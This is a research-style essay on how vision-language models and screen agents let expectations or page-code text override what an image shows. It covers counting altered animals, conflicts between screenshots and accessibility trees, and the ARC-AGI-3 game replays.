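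In a study with 78 participants, people who saw each picture for two seconds counted correctly on 94% of the altered animals. Those who saw it for a fifth of a second were right 50% of the time and gave the familiar number far more often. It makes sense for people to rely on expectation when they have barely seen a picture, but it is odd that the models did so with the image still in their input.

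### CounterCount and the parts to be counted

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test that focuses on small numbers. It has 554 pairs of images, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and covers 379 subjects, including animals, vehicles and logos. Both pictures in a pair have the same viewpoint, lighting and background. The researchers also marked the region containing the changed parts in each altered picture, so they could measure how the model processes that region.

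Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but those scores use the majority vote of 25 people per image, which hides individual mistakes. The models' answers on altered pictures were the familiar number 39.1% of the time and another wrong answer 11.4% of the time. The familiar number made up 77% of the errors, compared with the third that random choice would produce.

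Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, where the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%. A tester who used only ordinary pictures would have picked the wrong model for a job where unusual cases matter. The researchers switched off extended reasoning and limited answers to 128 tokens, so these scores measure quick answers rather than the best the models can do.

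The models did much worse with missing parts than with extra ones. When the researchers removed something, such as one of four legs, the models gave the familiar number 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when the researchers added something. Accuracy also differed by subject, at 20% for insects and other bugs and 82% for housing.

The researchers used the marked regions to measure the models' attention to the relevant parts of each picture at the last token before the answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the region was 35% higher when the answer was right than when it was wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, it was 20% higher. More attention to the region might produce correct answers, or large, clear ears might both attract more attention and be easier to count.

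Alzahrani and colleagues therefore increased the attention that selected parts of the network gave to the marked region, sometimes hiding the rest of the picture from those parts. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points across the 14 open models. The researchers tried 12 settings and kept the best one for each model, so this gain is an upper estimate for those settings. The models had some evidence they weren't using, but low attention of this kind accounts for little of a 42-point drop.

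Two simpler changes helped about as much. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did warning the model that some images had been altered and telling it to count only what it saw. Replacing the word "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, presumably because the model recognises the parrot anyway. In VLMBias, printing the subject's name on the image lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

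### How newer models score

The VLMBias scores from 2025 are out of date. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) lists VLMBias results for later models. It also gives scores on two tests whose pictures don't strongly contradict what a model expects. VLMsAreBlind has questions about simple shapes, such as whether two circles overlap, and CountBench tests ordinary counting.

| Model | Simple shapes | Ordinary counting | VLMBias |
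|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 High | 84.2% | 91.0% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.3% | 91.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 91.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.5% | 97.3% | 50.6% |
| Seed1.8 | 93.0% | 96.3% | 62.0% |

Doing well on neutral pictures evidently isn't enough to pass a conflict test. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, 2024) introduced a test with simple shapes, on which four leading models averaged 58%. Gemini 3 Pro later nearly solved that test but still failed about half of VLMBias. Seed1.8 scored slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro on shapes and ordinary counting but 11 points higher on the altered images.

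Scores rose further in spring 2026. A table in ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0*, updated in late April, gives 80.6% for Seed2.0 Lite, 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 66.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 42.8% for GPT-5.4 High. GPT-5.4 High scored far below Gemini 3.1 Pro on this test, although it came close on many of the other image tests in the table.

One company published both sets of VLMBias scores, and its own models score highest. The model card takes the scores for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from a technical report, not from the company's own tests. Its figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is eight points above what Vo and colleagues measured, so small differences between sources mean little. The rise from 24% to 73% across three versions of Gemini is too large to explain this way. But the VLMBias images have been public since 2025, and a developer could have trained a model on similar ones. Testing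 the models on a new set of altered objects would show whether they perceive the alterations or have learned to expect changes such as an extra leg in test pictures.

Later models count ordinary objects well. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% on Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.3% and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 88.3%. GPT-5.1 scored 91% on a different ordinary counting test but answered fewer than a quarter of the VLMBias questions correctly, so high scores on normal pictures do not predict how these newer models would handle pictures that contradict what they expect.

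### Detail the model missed or evidence it did not use

A model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog may never have made out the fifth leg. It may also have registered the leg and given the evidence too little weight. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) offers a formula that contains both possibilities. Its researchers found that they could predict a model's preference between two answers by adding up three terms:

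log odds = prior log odds + w_image × image evidence + w_text × text evidence

The evidence terms measure how strongly the image alone and the text alone favour an answer, and the weights w measure the model's bias towards each source. The image evidence is small if the model never resolved the detail, while w_image is small if the model underuses what it resolved.

A strong prior makes either fault costly. As with the settings toggle, a reading wins only if it is more reliable than the prior. If the model gives odds of 999 to 1 that a dog has four legs, a reading of "five" has to be more than 99.9% reliable, even with full weight on the image. If w_image is 0.5, the evidence has to be the square of what it was before, so the reading may be wrong only about once in a million times. (A real questioner's interest in a dog's legs is itself a hint that something is unusual, which should lower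 the prior.)

To find out which fault was responsible, Vo and colleagues tested the parts of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. Its image encoder turns a picture into numbers, which a language model with 0.5 billion parameters uses to answer. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals, and it was right 95.26% of the time. The full model was right 49.71% of the time, which is chance, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. A classifier on the language model's last layer still scored 89%. The researchers conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and that the language model overrides it.

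There is good evidence that some usable difference survives through the whole network, but it is less certain that this difference is the number of legs. The researchers trained the classifier on about 5,600 generated images, and the editing program that added a leg may have left other traces it could learn. The full model also did poorly on plain rectangles, where it has no familiar answer to fall back on. It told four from five only 66% of the time, while the classifier scored 99%. This model therefore has trouble turning the information in its encoder into a count, even without a prior against the correct answer.

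*Blinded by Language* compared vision-language models with their own image encoders. The full models were 10% to 15% less accurate than the encoders at recognising objects, which is consistent with the language model underusing the encoder's features. But they were much better than the encoders at counting and at judging relations between objects. The comparison also depends on how testers score free text, since a model can lose points for the format of a correct answer. The results show that a language model can fail to use what its encoder provides, but they don't explain the counting errors.

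Models trained to point at objects give stronger evidence that a machine can see the legs. Moondream-2B, a model with only 2 billion parameters, lists the position of every object it counts. It scored 74% on the altered animals, where the five large models averaged 2%. Molmo-72B scored 90% on the animals when it pointed, but unlike Moondream, it pointed on only some of the questions, perhaps the easier ones. These results show that the pictures are readable, but not that o3 or Gemini had read them, because those models have different encoders.

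Other results suggest that the large models really did miss details. Removing the background, which makes the subject harder to recognise, lowered the share of familiar answers in VLMBias from 76% to 35%. Accuracy rose only about half as much, from 17% to 38%. Other wrong answers rose from 7% to 27%, so the prior had been masking many counting errors.

The researchers also showed o4-mini labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. It then gave the animal's usual number of legs 13% of the time, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8% because it mostly gave some other wrong number. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. About three quarters of the animals had five legs, so answering "five" every time would have scored about 75%, and GPT-4.1's improvement may not mean that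 it could see the legs once it stopped assuming the usual number.

More recent models still struggle with detail in hard pictures. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and none scored above 60% at counting objects in images. Students had chosen the questions because models from October 2025 failed them, and fewer than 50 questions in the whole benchmark combined a picture with a text answer. The result shows that some pictures are still difficult for models to count from, but it doesn't measure how often users will meet one.

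Both faults therefore seem to occur, in proportions that vary by model. A tester can estimate these proportions by asking the model to count plain shapes that match the parts in the picture, such as five bars with the size and spacing of the dog's legs. If the model counts the bars reliably but still says the dog has four legs, a sharper image is unlikely to help.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

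Reasoning at length might help a model catch its own assumption, or it might weaken the picture's influence as the model's own text grows. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) supports the second possibility. It compared image models trained to reason with models that lacked this training. The reasoning models were less accurate on general visual benchmarks and more often described things that weren't in the image. They also gave less attention to the image and more to the instruction, and attention to the image fell further as the reasoning grew longer.

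The models in that comparison were trained differently, so the worse results may have come from the training rather than the longer reasoning. CounterCount tests this more cleanly by switching reasoning on and off in the same four open models. With reasoning on, accuracy on the altered pictures rose slightly instead of falling, by 3.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 4.6 points on open-ended ones.

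In VLMBias, reasoning models' accuracy rose to about 40% as they reasoned longer, then fell. The share of familiar answers fell throughout, so at the longest lengths the models more often gave answers that were neither familiar nor correct. But Vo and colleagues didn't control how long the models reasoned. The models probably reasoned longest about the hardest pictures, which would lower accuracy at those lengths even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

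The kind of object being counted seems to matter more than how long the model reasons. GPT-5 got 85% of the chess questions right but only 5% of the animal questions. A model can go through the fixed squares of a chessboard one by one in words, but overlapping legs have no such order. If the model first describes the picture as showing four legs, more text about that description won't correct the error. When o4-mini could also crop and enlarge images, its accuracy kept rising as it spent more time. However, it used these tools on only 30% of the questions, and its overall score rose by just two points.

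### Where the unusual picture matters

A fair objection to this test is that five-legged dogs hardly exist. In an app that captions holiday photographs, a model that assumes dogs have four legs will almost always be right, so its low score on VLMBias matters little there. That assumption may even improve its captions when a leg is hidden behind a bush.

The objection fails when the user is looking for the exception. A factory inspector checks parts to find the one with a missing bolt, a customs officer examines a shoe because a fourth stripe may mean it is counterfeit, and a radiologist needs to know about an extra rib. Similarly, an agent checking its own work expects the file to be saved, and the check is useful only if the agent would notice that it wasn't.

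Suppose 10 of 10,000 assembled parts lack a bolt, and a model overlooks missing bolts about 65% of the time, the rate at which the CounterCount models overlooked removed features. It would pass six or seven of the ten faulty parts, but if it made no other mistakes, its accuracy would still be above 99.9%. It would also undercount the faults, because every error would be a faulty part marked as complete.

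The 65% comes from generated pictures and quick answers, so it doesn't predict how a model would perform in a real factory. Someone choosing a model for a factory can photograph an ordinary part before and after removing a bolt. Testing the model on a few hundred such pairs, with different bolts missing and some parts left intact, would measure the error that matters there and avoid any traces left by an image generator.

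## Tracing an agent's belief about a screen to its source

Many screen agents receive the same screen as both an image and code describing its structure. These two inputs can contradict each other, just as a picture of a five-legged dog contradicts what a model learned in training. An agent that reports a button's label correctly may have read it in the screenshot, copied it from the page's code or guessed it. Zhang and colleagues devised a procedure to tell these sources apart, which anyone who controls an agent's inputs can repeat.

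### Changing one source at a time

A probe consists of a screenshot, the matching structure and a question about one visible detail, such as the text of a highlighted control. The model chooses between two answers, and the correct one is whatever the screen shows. The tester asks the question several times, changing one source at a time. In the earlier example, the screen shows "Reservations" and the tester edits the code to read "Budget Truck".

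| Condition | Screenshot | Structure | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Reservations | Reservations | Whether the model can answer the question |
| Structure changed | Reservations | Budget Truck | Whether it follows the structure |
| Screenshot changed | Budget Truck | Reservations | Whether it follows the pixels |
| Screenshot only | Reservations | Removed | Whether it can read the screen |
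| Structure only | Removed | Present | Whether it can read the structure |
| No evidence | Label covered | Removed | What its prior favours |

The first two conditions differ only in the structure, so if the answer changes from "Reservations" to "Budget Truck", the edit caused the change.

The last condition, a blind run for the label alone, shows how often the model would pick "Reservations" anyway. Zhang and colleagues define this condition but report no rates for it, so their results don't show how strong the priors were.

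The main web test uses 120 pieces of text from real pages, each replaced in the code with another string from the same page. Other probes cover icons on phones and desktops, and 225 come from live websites where the code and the screen already didn't match.

### The Perception-Fusion Gap

The study's main measure covers only the probes that a model answers correctly from the screenshot alone. The Perception-Fusion Gap (PFG) is the share of these that the model answers with the structure's value once it has both sources:

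PFG = probes read correctly and then answered from the structure ÷ probes read correctly

Here is an invented set of eight probes:

| Detail | Screen | Edited structure | Answer from screenshot only | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort order | Newest | Price | Newest | Price |
| Cart | 3 items | 2 items | 3 items | 2 items |
| Wi-Fi | Off | On | Off | On |
| Open tab | Billing | Profile | Billing | Billing |
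| Delivery | 9 May | 7 May | 9 May | 9 May |
| Button | Delete | Archive | Delete | Delete |
| Seat | 14B | 14D | 14D | 14D |
| Price | $58 | $53 | $53 | $53 |

Without the structure, the model read six of the eight screens correctly. With the edited structure, it gave the structure's value on three of those six, so the gap is 3/6, or 50%. It gave the structure's value on five of all eight probes, or 63%, but those five include the seat and the price, which it had misread even without the structure. The gap leaves those two out so that errors in reading the screen don't inflate it. If nobody had edited the structure, the same model could have answered all eight questions correctly.

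A model might also get the screenshot-only question right without reading the label, for example because the rest of the page is about reservations. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed the open models just the label, cropped from the screenshot. They then recalculated the gap using only the labels that a model could read from the crop.

### Reading the screen and answering from the code

| Model | Correct from screenshot only | Gap | Gap after the crop check |
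|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 30% | 34% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 45% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 51% | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 90% | 57% | – |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 69% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 71% | 77% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 75% | 75% |

The crop check hardly changed the gaps. Lucky guesses can't explain them either, even though each question has only two answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misread 7% of the crops. If those errors were random guesses, about another 7% of its answers were right by chance. Even if it followed the structure on all of those, the gap among the labels it actually read would be (0.34 × 0.93 − 0.07)/0.86, or about 29%.

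The gap shows which source decided the answer, but following the page's code may have been sensible, because the model, unlike the tester, doesn't know about the edit. Suppose a model reads labels correctly 90% of the time and the page's code matches the screen 99% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the chance that the reading is wrong and the code right is 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099, while the reverse has a chance of 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. The code is then 11 times as likely to be right. If the code matched the screen only 90% of the time, the two would be equally likely to be right.

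Real structure is sometimes less than 99% reliable. In a large collection of Android screens, human annotators found that 10.6% of the entries in the structure had no valid counterpart on the screen.

The models relied more on structure when they could not read the screen. Zhang and colleagues blurred the target until two models scored close to chance, and correct structure then raised their accuracy to 95% and 100%. When the structure was wrong, the models repeated the wrong value on 84% and 92% of the blurred probes, compared with 45% and 72% when the screen was clear.

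A preference for text is therefore only one possible cause of a large gap. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, evidence from a passage was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as evidence from an image, partly because a passage states the answer while a model has to interpret an image. Two of the four models gave more weight to images, but they could still follow the text because its evidence was stronger.

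Two people who saw both sources for 120 of the probes chose the structure's value 3% of the time. This comparison probably makes the models look worse than they are, because the people were asked for the value on the screen and could answer "cannot tell", while the models received a neutral question. When the prompt described the screenshot as authoritative, GPT-5.4 followed the structure on 10% of the web probes instead of 55%.

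Just putting the image before the structure lowered GPT-5.4's rate to 24%. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) warns that a model's apparent reliance on text can be partly due to the order of its inputs, so a tester should try both orders.

### Page text that is out of date

Live websites produce conflicts between code and screenshot without any editing. Zhang and colleagues saved a page's code, let the page update and then took the screenshot, so tickers, clocks and counters had changed. When given both, the four open models reported the outdated value from the code on 38% to 88% of these probes. With only 42 probes from 11 sites, each rate is uncertain by more than ten percentage points.

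When the structure held a description that differed from the visible text, such as a label for screen readers, the same models followed the structure on at most 8% of probes. They evidently didn't copy just any text from the code. An old price looks like an answer to a question about the price, but a description of a button often doesn't look like an answer to the question asked.

The order of capture also matters. If the software takes the screenshot a few seconds before it reads the code, the code is more current, and an agent that follows it will be right about the page's present state. An agent's copy of a file, database record or shared document can also become outdated as soon as someone changes the original, as *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) points out.

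On phones, the structure can list elements that the screen doesn't show. Two people confirmed 114 such cases. Given only the screenshot, three of the open models often recognised that the element was absent. When the structure was added, they called the element visible in 63% to 98% of those cases. Qwen3-VL-30B did so in only 2%, although it had one of the largest gaps on web text. A larger model may therefore be safer with one kind of conflict but worse with another.

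### Removing the copied value

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the structure changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers. They took web probes on which the model had followed the structure and set the numbers representing the false label inside the model to zero. The model returned to the screen's label in 63% of these cases, compared with 3% when they instead erased the same number of random tokens from the structure.

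The false label itself therefore caused many of the wrong answers. The effect was smaller in InternVL3-8B, which had the largest gap. Removing the label restored the screen's answer in 30% of cases, compared with 8% when random tokens were removed. If the label were the only cause, removing it should have restored nearly all the answers, because the model could usually read the screen without the structure. Zeroed tokens are also an unusual input, which may have disrupted some answers. On desktop icons, removing the false value from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's input made almost no difference, so the cause of those errors was more spread out.

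Nobody outside OpenAI can alter GPT-5.4 in this way, but a tester can delete the label from the prompt. Deleting only the label reduced GPT-5.4's false answers from 55% of web probes to 14%.

### Why following structure differs from following a prior

Structure is part of the observation. An agent that copies a label from the page's code has a grounded belief, because the belief would change if the code changed, even though it never read the pixels. A belief that comes from the prior would stay the same. Suppose a button usually says "Save", and three agents each rely on a single source:

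| The agent relies on | Both sources say "Save" | Screen "Save", structure "Export" | Screen "Export", structure "Save" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Save | Save | Export |
| Structure | Save | Export | Save |
| A prior for "Save" | Save | Save | Save |

All three pass an ordinary test, because the structure usually matches the screen and the usual label is usually right. The ComponentBench paper, *The UI interactions that still break computer-use agents*, tests agents on modern web pages, giving them a screenshot and an accessibility tree. Gemini 3 Flash completes 89.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completes 81.5%, but we can't tell from these scores which source either model used. The source matters when something goes wrong, because updating the structure would help an agent that had copied an old label from it, but not one that never consulted it.

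Changing only the structure can also mislead a tester, because the agent with a prior for "Save" then looks like one that reads the pixels, and an agent with a prior for "Export" looks like one that copies the code. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) avoided this in *The Illusion of Grounding* by testing each conflict in both directions. In one item the photograph showed A and the accompanying text claimed B, and in its partner the photograph showed B and the text claimed A. Four small open models gave the same answer both times in 28% to 41% of pairs, so in those pairs they favoured one answer whichever source supported it.

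InternVL3-8B consistently followed the image in 52% of these pairs and the text in 15%, although it had followed structure more than any other model on the web pages. The researchers ran a compressed version of the model, but the contrast still makes it risky to assume that a model's preference on photographs will hold on screens.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, a prior can't explain an answer that changes when only the structure changes. GPT-5.4 kept the screen's label on 45% of web probes when the structure changed, but gave the screenshot's new label on only 35% when the screenshot changed instead. The difference may be because a prior supplied some of the answers that matched the unchanged screen, or because GPT-5.4 found the redrawn labels harder to read.

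### From the belief to the click

The researchers next asked agents to click the element with a given label, on an Android emulator and in a set of simple web tasks. Each agent received a screenshot and a list of elements with their text and coordinates. To make the list conflict with the screenshot, they swapped the target's text with another element's in the list and left everything else unchanged.

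When three general open models named their target by its number in the list, they made errors on at most 5% of clicks without a conflict and on 91% to 100% with one. The form of the action made a large difference. Here is how Qwen2.5-VL-7B did on the same 256 Android probes when only the required format changed:

| How the agent names its target | Errors without conflict | Errors with conflict | Followed structure in conflict |
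|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 43% | 50% | 11% |
| Element ID | 12% | 84% | 64% |
| Number in the list | 4% | 95% | 90% |
| Text label | 2% | 100% | 98% |

Using coordinates protected the agent from the false labels, but the agent was bad at giving coordinates. Its error rate is 43% + 7% × q with coordinates and 4% + 91% × q with list numbers, where q is the share of clicks affected by a conflict. List numbers therefore produce fewer errors unless conflicts affect more than about 46% of clicks. The balance is different for models trained to give coordinates. UGround-7B and Aguvis-7B made errors on 5% and 11% of web conflicts, and on 36% and 20% of Android conflicts. They followed the structure on at most 7% of probes in either setting.

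An agent can read the screen correctly and still click the wrong list number, because the right entry has a false name and the agent can identify it only by matching coordinates to the picture. Zhang and colleagues split 120 of GPT-5.4's responses by the label it had stated in a separate question. It clicked the wrong element in 65% of cases where it had stated the structure's label and 26% where it had stated the screen's. The researchers conclude that the wrong belief led to the wrong click. But all the other responses in both groups were "not found", so GPT-5.4 never clicked the right element, even after reading the screen correctly. The list format may also explain why telling the open models to trust the screenshot, one of the study's three remedies, hardly changed their clicks.

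A coordinate agent that ignores false structure may still not have read the button. When Cheng and colleagues erased the button that Aguvis-7B should have clicked, the agent still clicked within 50 pixels of its original click 97% of the time. On cropped screens it did so less than 1% of the time, which suggests that it relied on the surrounding layout rather than memorised coordinates.

Zhang and colleagues also added a list entry for an element that wasn't on the screen and told the agent to act on it. Even when required to answer with coordinates, Qwen2.5-VL-7B clicked the listed position on 84% of probes and OS-Atlas-7B on all of them. The list gave coordinates for every element, so the agents could copy a position without finding anything there. *GUI-HalluBench* (2026) describes a similar error in which the model itself makes up the element and gives plausible coordinates for it.

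### One wrong click at the start

An agent that clicks the wrong thing then sees a new screen and might correct itself. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran three open models on web tasks of up to six clicks, with 62 episodes per model. When the sources always agreed, the models completed 77% to 86% of episodes. When the structure was wrong at the first step and correct from then on, they completed only 21% to 29%.

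Agents that had followed the false structure still recovered in 41% to 63% of episodes when the task normally took one click, but in at most 3% when it normally took two or more. The earlier calculation for a 20-step task assumed that one wrong step makes the whole task fail, and that was almost true in these longer episodes.

The 3% depends on whether agents could undo their mistakes as well as whether they noticed them. In 30 of the 62 episodes, the agent had to click buttons in a set order, and the researchers describe the wrong click as a commitment to an unrecoverable branch. A person who took over after that click might also have failed. Many desktop programs have an undo command, so an agent that noticed its error there would have a better chance of recovering.

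### Newer agents with the same two sources

The full set of tests covers only four open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. The three closed models, all from OpenAI, were run on only part of the set in June 2026. GPT-5.4 was the most capable of them, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, so the rates may not hold for current agents.

Newer agents still receive both sources. *SEAM* (2026), which tests whether agents commit harmful acts, gives models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol a screenshot and a list of the page's controls. The list leaves out body text such as emails, so an agent can copy a button's name from the list but has to read an email from the screenshot.

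Structure is often incomplete as well. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of screens that developers use to train agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. Among input controls, the share was 73%. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes CUA Driver, a current tool that returns a screenshot with the accessibility tree because the tree can omit or misrepresent a control. Agents using it are also told to refresh the numbers of listed elements before acting, since the numbers can change between steps.

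*OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across several platforms, avoids the conflict by giving agents only screenshots in its main test. But this also gives up the benefits of structured input. *StateAct* (2026) made program state the main source of information for Claude Opus 4.8 and left visual work to a separate helper agent. Success on a benchmark of long tasks rose from 20.6% to 26.9%, at about a ninth of the cost.

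Agents that see only screenshots can still form wrong beliefs about the screen. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, had a language model label the failures of GPT-5.4 mini, which worked from screenshots on the desktop benchmark OSWorld. By these labels, the rate of misread screens was 73.1%. One such error is believing that a dialog is open when it isn't. The agent had no structured description of the screen to copy this belief from. It may have failed to see the screen clearly, or it may have expected its last click to open the dialog and never checked. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, test the ability to work out from successive screens what an action changed, which would help with the second problem. They note that the next screenshot may arrive late or show an unrelated change, which an agent can mistake for progress.

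## Reading the steps behind a success or a failure

A tester can often find the cause of an agent's wrong belief by changing the input and rerunning the task. But someone judging a past run has only its record: the observations, the actions, their results and whatever reasoning the developer lets outsiders see.

### Four things to compare at each step

For each step, the reader needs to know what the observation contained, what the agent wrote that it saw, what it expected its action to do, and what the action did. Here is an invented record of an agent that has to save a document and send it to a colleague:

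| Step | On the screen | What the agent wrote that it saw | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A warning about unsaved changes | The ordinary save dialog | The bottom-right button will save the file | The program saved a copy called "draft (2)" |
| 2 | "draft" and "draft (2)" | The updated "draft" | "draft" will open with the new text | "draft" opened with the old text |
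| 3 | The old text | The new text | Sending the file will finish the task | The colleague received the old version |

At step 1 the agent's description was wrong but its prediction came true, so a test that ended there would have counted a success. At step 2 the prediction failed, which gave the agent a chance to notice its mistake. At step 3 it still described the text it had predicted instead of the text on the screen, which is good evidence that it relied on its expectation.

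Predictions help only if the agent writes them before it sees the result and they could turn out to be wrong. A prediction like "The page will update" fits almost any result. Many agents don't write predictions, and asking for them changes the agent's behaviour to some extent.

Successful runs need reading too. *AgentLens* (2026) sorted 1,136 coding-agent runs that had produced correct fixes and classed 122 of them (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", runs that happened to pass despite a weak process. That share depends on the study's thresholds. Other runs took an unusual but valid route, so an unexpected approach alone doesn't show that a success was lucky.

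### A puzzle that opened sooner with poorer information

A lockbox is a mechanical puzzle whose parts block one another in a hidden pattern. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, gave one to a robot arm controlled by OpenAI's o1. The box had four movable joints with two positions each, and o1 had 20 moves to free the target joint. Before each move, o1 received a camera image, a camera image with depth, or an exact text description of every joint's position. It replied with a short description of what it saw, a choice of joint and a reason. The researchers could then compare its description with the true state.

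With either camera images or the exact description as input, o1 opened the box in 80% of trials. It reached that rate after 11 moves with the images and after 15 with the description. A fixed strategy based on how people solve such puzzles reached 80% within 9 moves and eventually opened every box.

The agent, o1, needed fewer moves with camera images than with the exact description, even though the records show that it misjudged the result of its last move more often with the images. It made this error 21.7% of the time on average with images, and at least once in every trial, compared with 4.9% of the time with the description. The errors with the description can't have come from misreading an image, since the text gave the correct positions.

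Each condition had ten trials, so 80% is eight boxes, and the comparison of 11 moves with 15 depends on when the eighth box opened. The camera condition was also ahead at most earlier points, but the evidence is still limited. An image might contain useful clues about the mechanism that the text left out.

Zenkri and Brock therefore tested the effect of errors directly, in a simulation that gave GPT-4o text descriptions instead of images. With a set probability, they told it the opposite of what its move had done. With true feedback, it succeeded in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%). When 40% of the feedback was false, it succeeded in roughly 20 of 30, about 2.85 times as often. Its success rate fell again when more than 40% of the feedback was false.

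At the best setting, each report had a 40% chance of being false. An agent that used feedback well would have done worse there than with true feedback. Judging from the records, GPT-4o probably did worse with true feedback because it often repeated the same sequence of three or more moves. If a joint doesn't move, the next observation is the same as the last one, and the model tends to respond in the same way. A false report gives it something new to respond to. These loops were about 26% less common at the 40% setting than with true feedback, and success was lower where loops were more common.

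This explanation is plausible, but the correlation arises partly because a trial ends when the box opens, so a quick success leaves less time for a loop to form. A better test would keep the feedback true and stop the agent from repeating a sequence. If success rose just as much, the loops would be the cause. Comparing the results with those of an agent that moved joints at random would also show how much of the improvement required any reasoning.

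Both models are old, and the researchers used GPT-4o in the simulation partly because o1 would have been too expensive, so we can infer little about current agents from these rates. But anyone who improved this agent's camera to raise its score might have made it slower, and could not have learned why from the success rate alone.

### Mistaking a new game for an old one

In a familiar program, an agent that guesses correctly usually makes the same click as one that reads the screen correctly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of reasoning, tried to remove that overlap. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small games designed to resemble no existing game. They contain no words, numbers or recognisable objects, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell.

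The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level scores 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. The first level is deliberately easy, and an agent acting at random sometimes passes it.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and then checked the findings by hand.

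The models often noticed what an action did but didn't work out how it helped. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by step 4 that one key rotated a container and by step 6 that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined these into the required plan of turning the container and then dipping it to copy a target picture. The first two columns of a record like this would match even though the agent failed.

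In other games, the models noticed a resemblance to a game they knew and adopted that game's rules. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout and scored zero. Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong also come up in the replays. Starting from a known game was reasonable, especially since the official prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The mistake was to keep playing by the known game's rules after they had failed in the new one.

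A success in the game ka59 was more misleading than these failures. Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported the active character. This belief was wrong, but the clicks still worked well enough to clear the level, and Opus's score included credit for it. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus turned its false theory into a new rule, that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

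The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on one wrong theory and pursue it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea and then not act on it. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Telling an agent to consider more possibilities might help with the first kind of failure but would probably make the second worse.

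The analysis gives examples but doesn't count how often each failure occurred. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard test, so its traces come from a separate run designed to get fuller descriptions of how it interpreted the game. Asking for an interpretation may have produced some of the comparisons with known games.

### What GPT-6 Astra kept between turns

These failures did not last long. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% in the second set-up.

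The set-ups differ in what the model retains from one turn to the next. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write in its visible replies. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for the model. The table shows how the score depended on the amount of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
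|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When its earlier reasoning was preserved, Astra did almost as well with no extra reasoning as with the maximum. The games and the model were the same in the standard set-up, so most of its failures there seem to come from losing what it had worked out. The low score at low effort fits this explanation. A model that reasons in hidden text loses that text at the end of the turn, but with reasoning switched off it may do more of its work in the reply, which it keeps. This is a guess that the table alone can't confirm.

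Astra's 62.7% is the fair comparison with GPT-5.5's 0.43%, because both scores come from the standard set-up. Astra reached 99.9% with a better memory, and some of the older models' confusion may also have come from forgetting.

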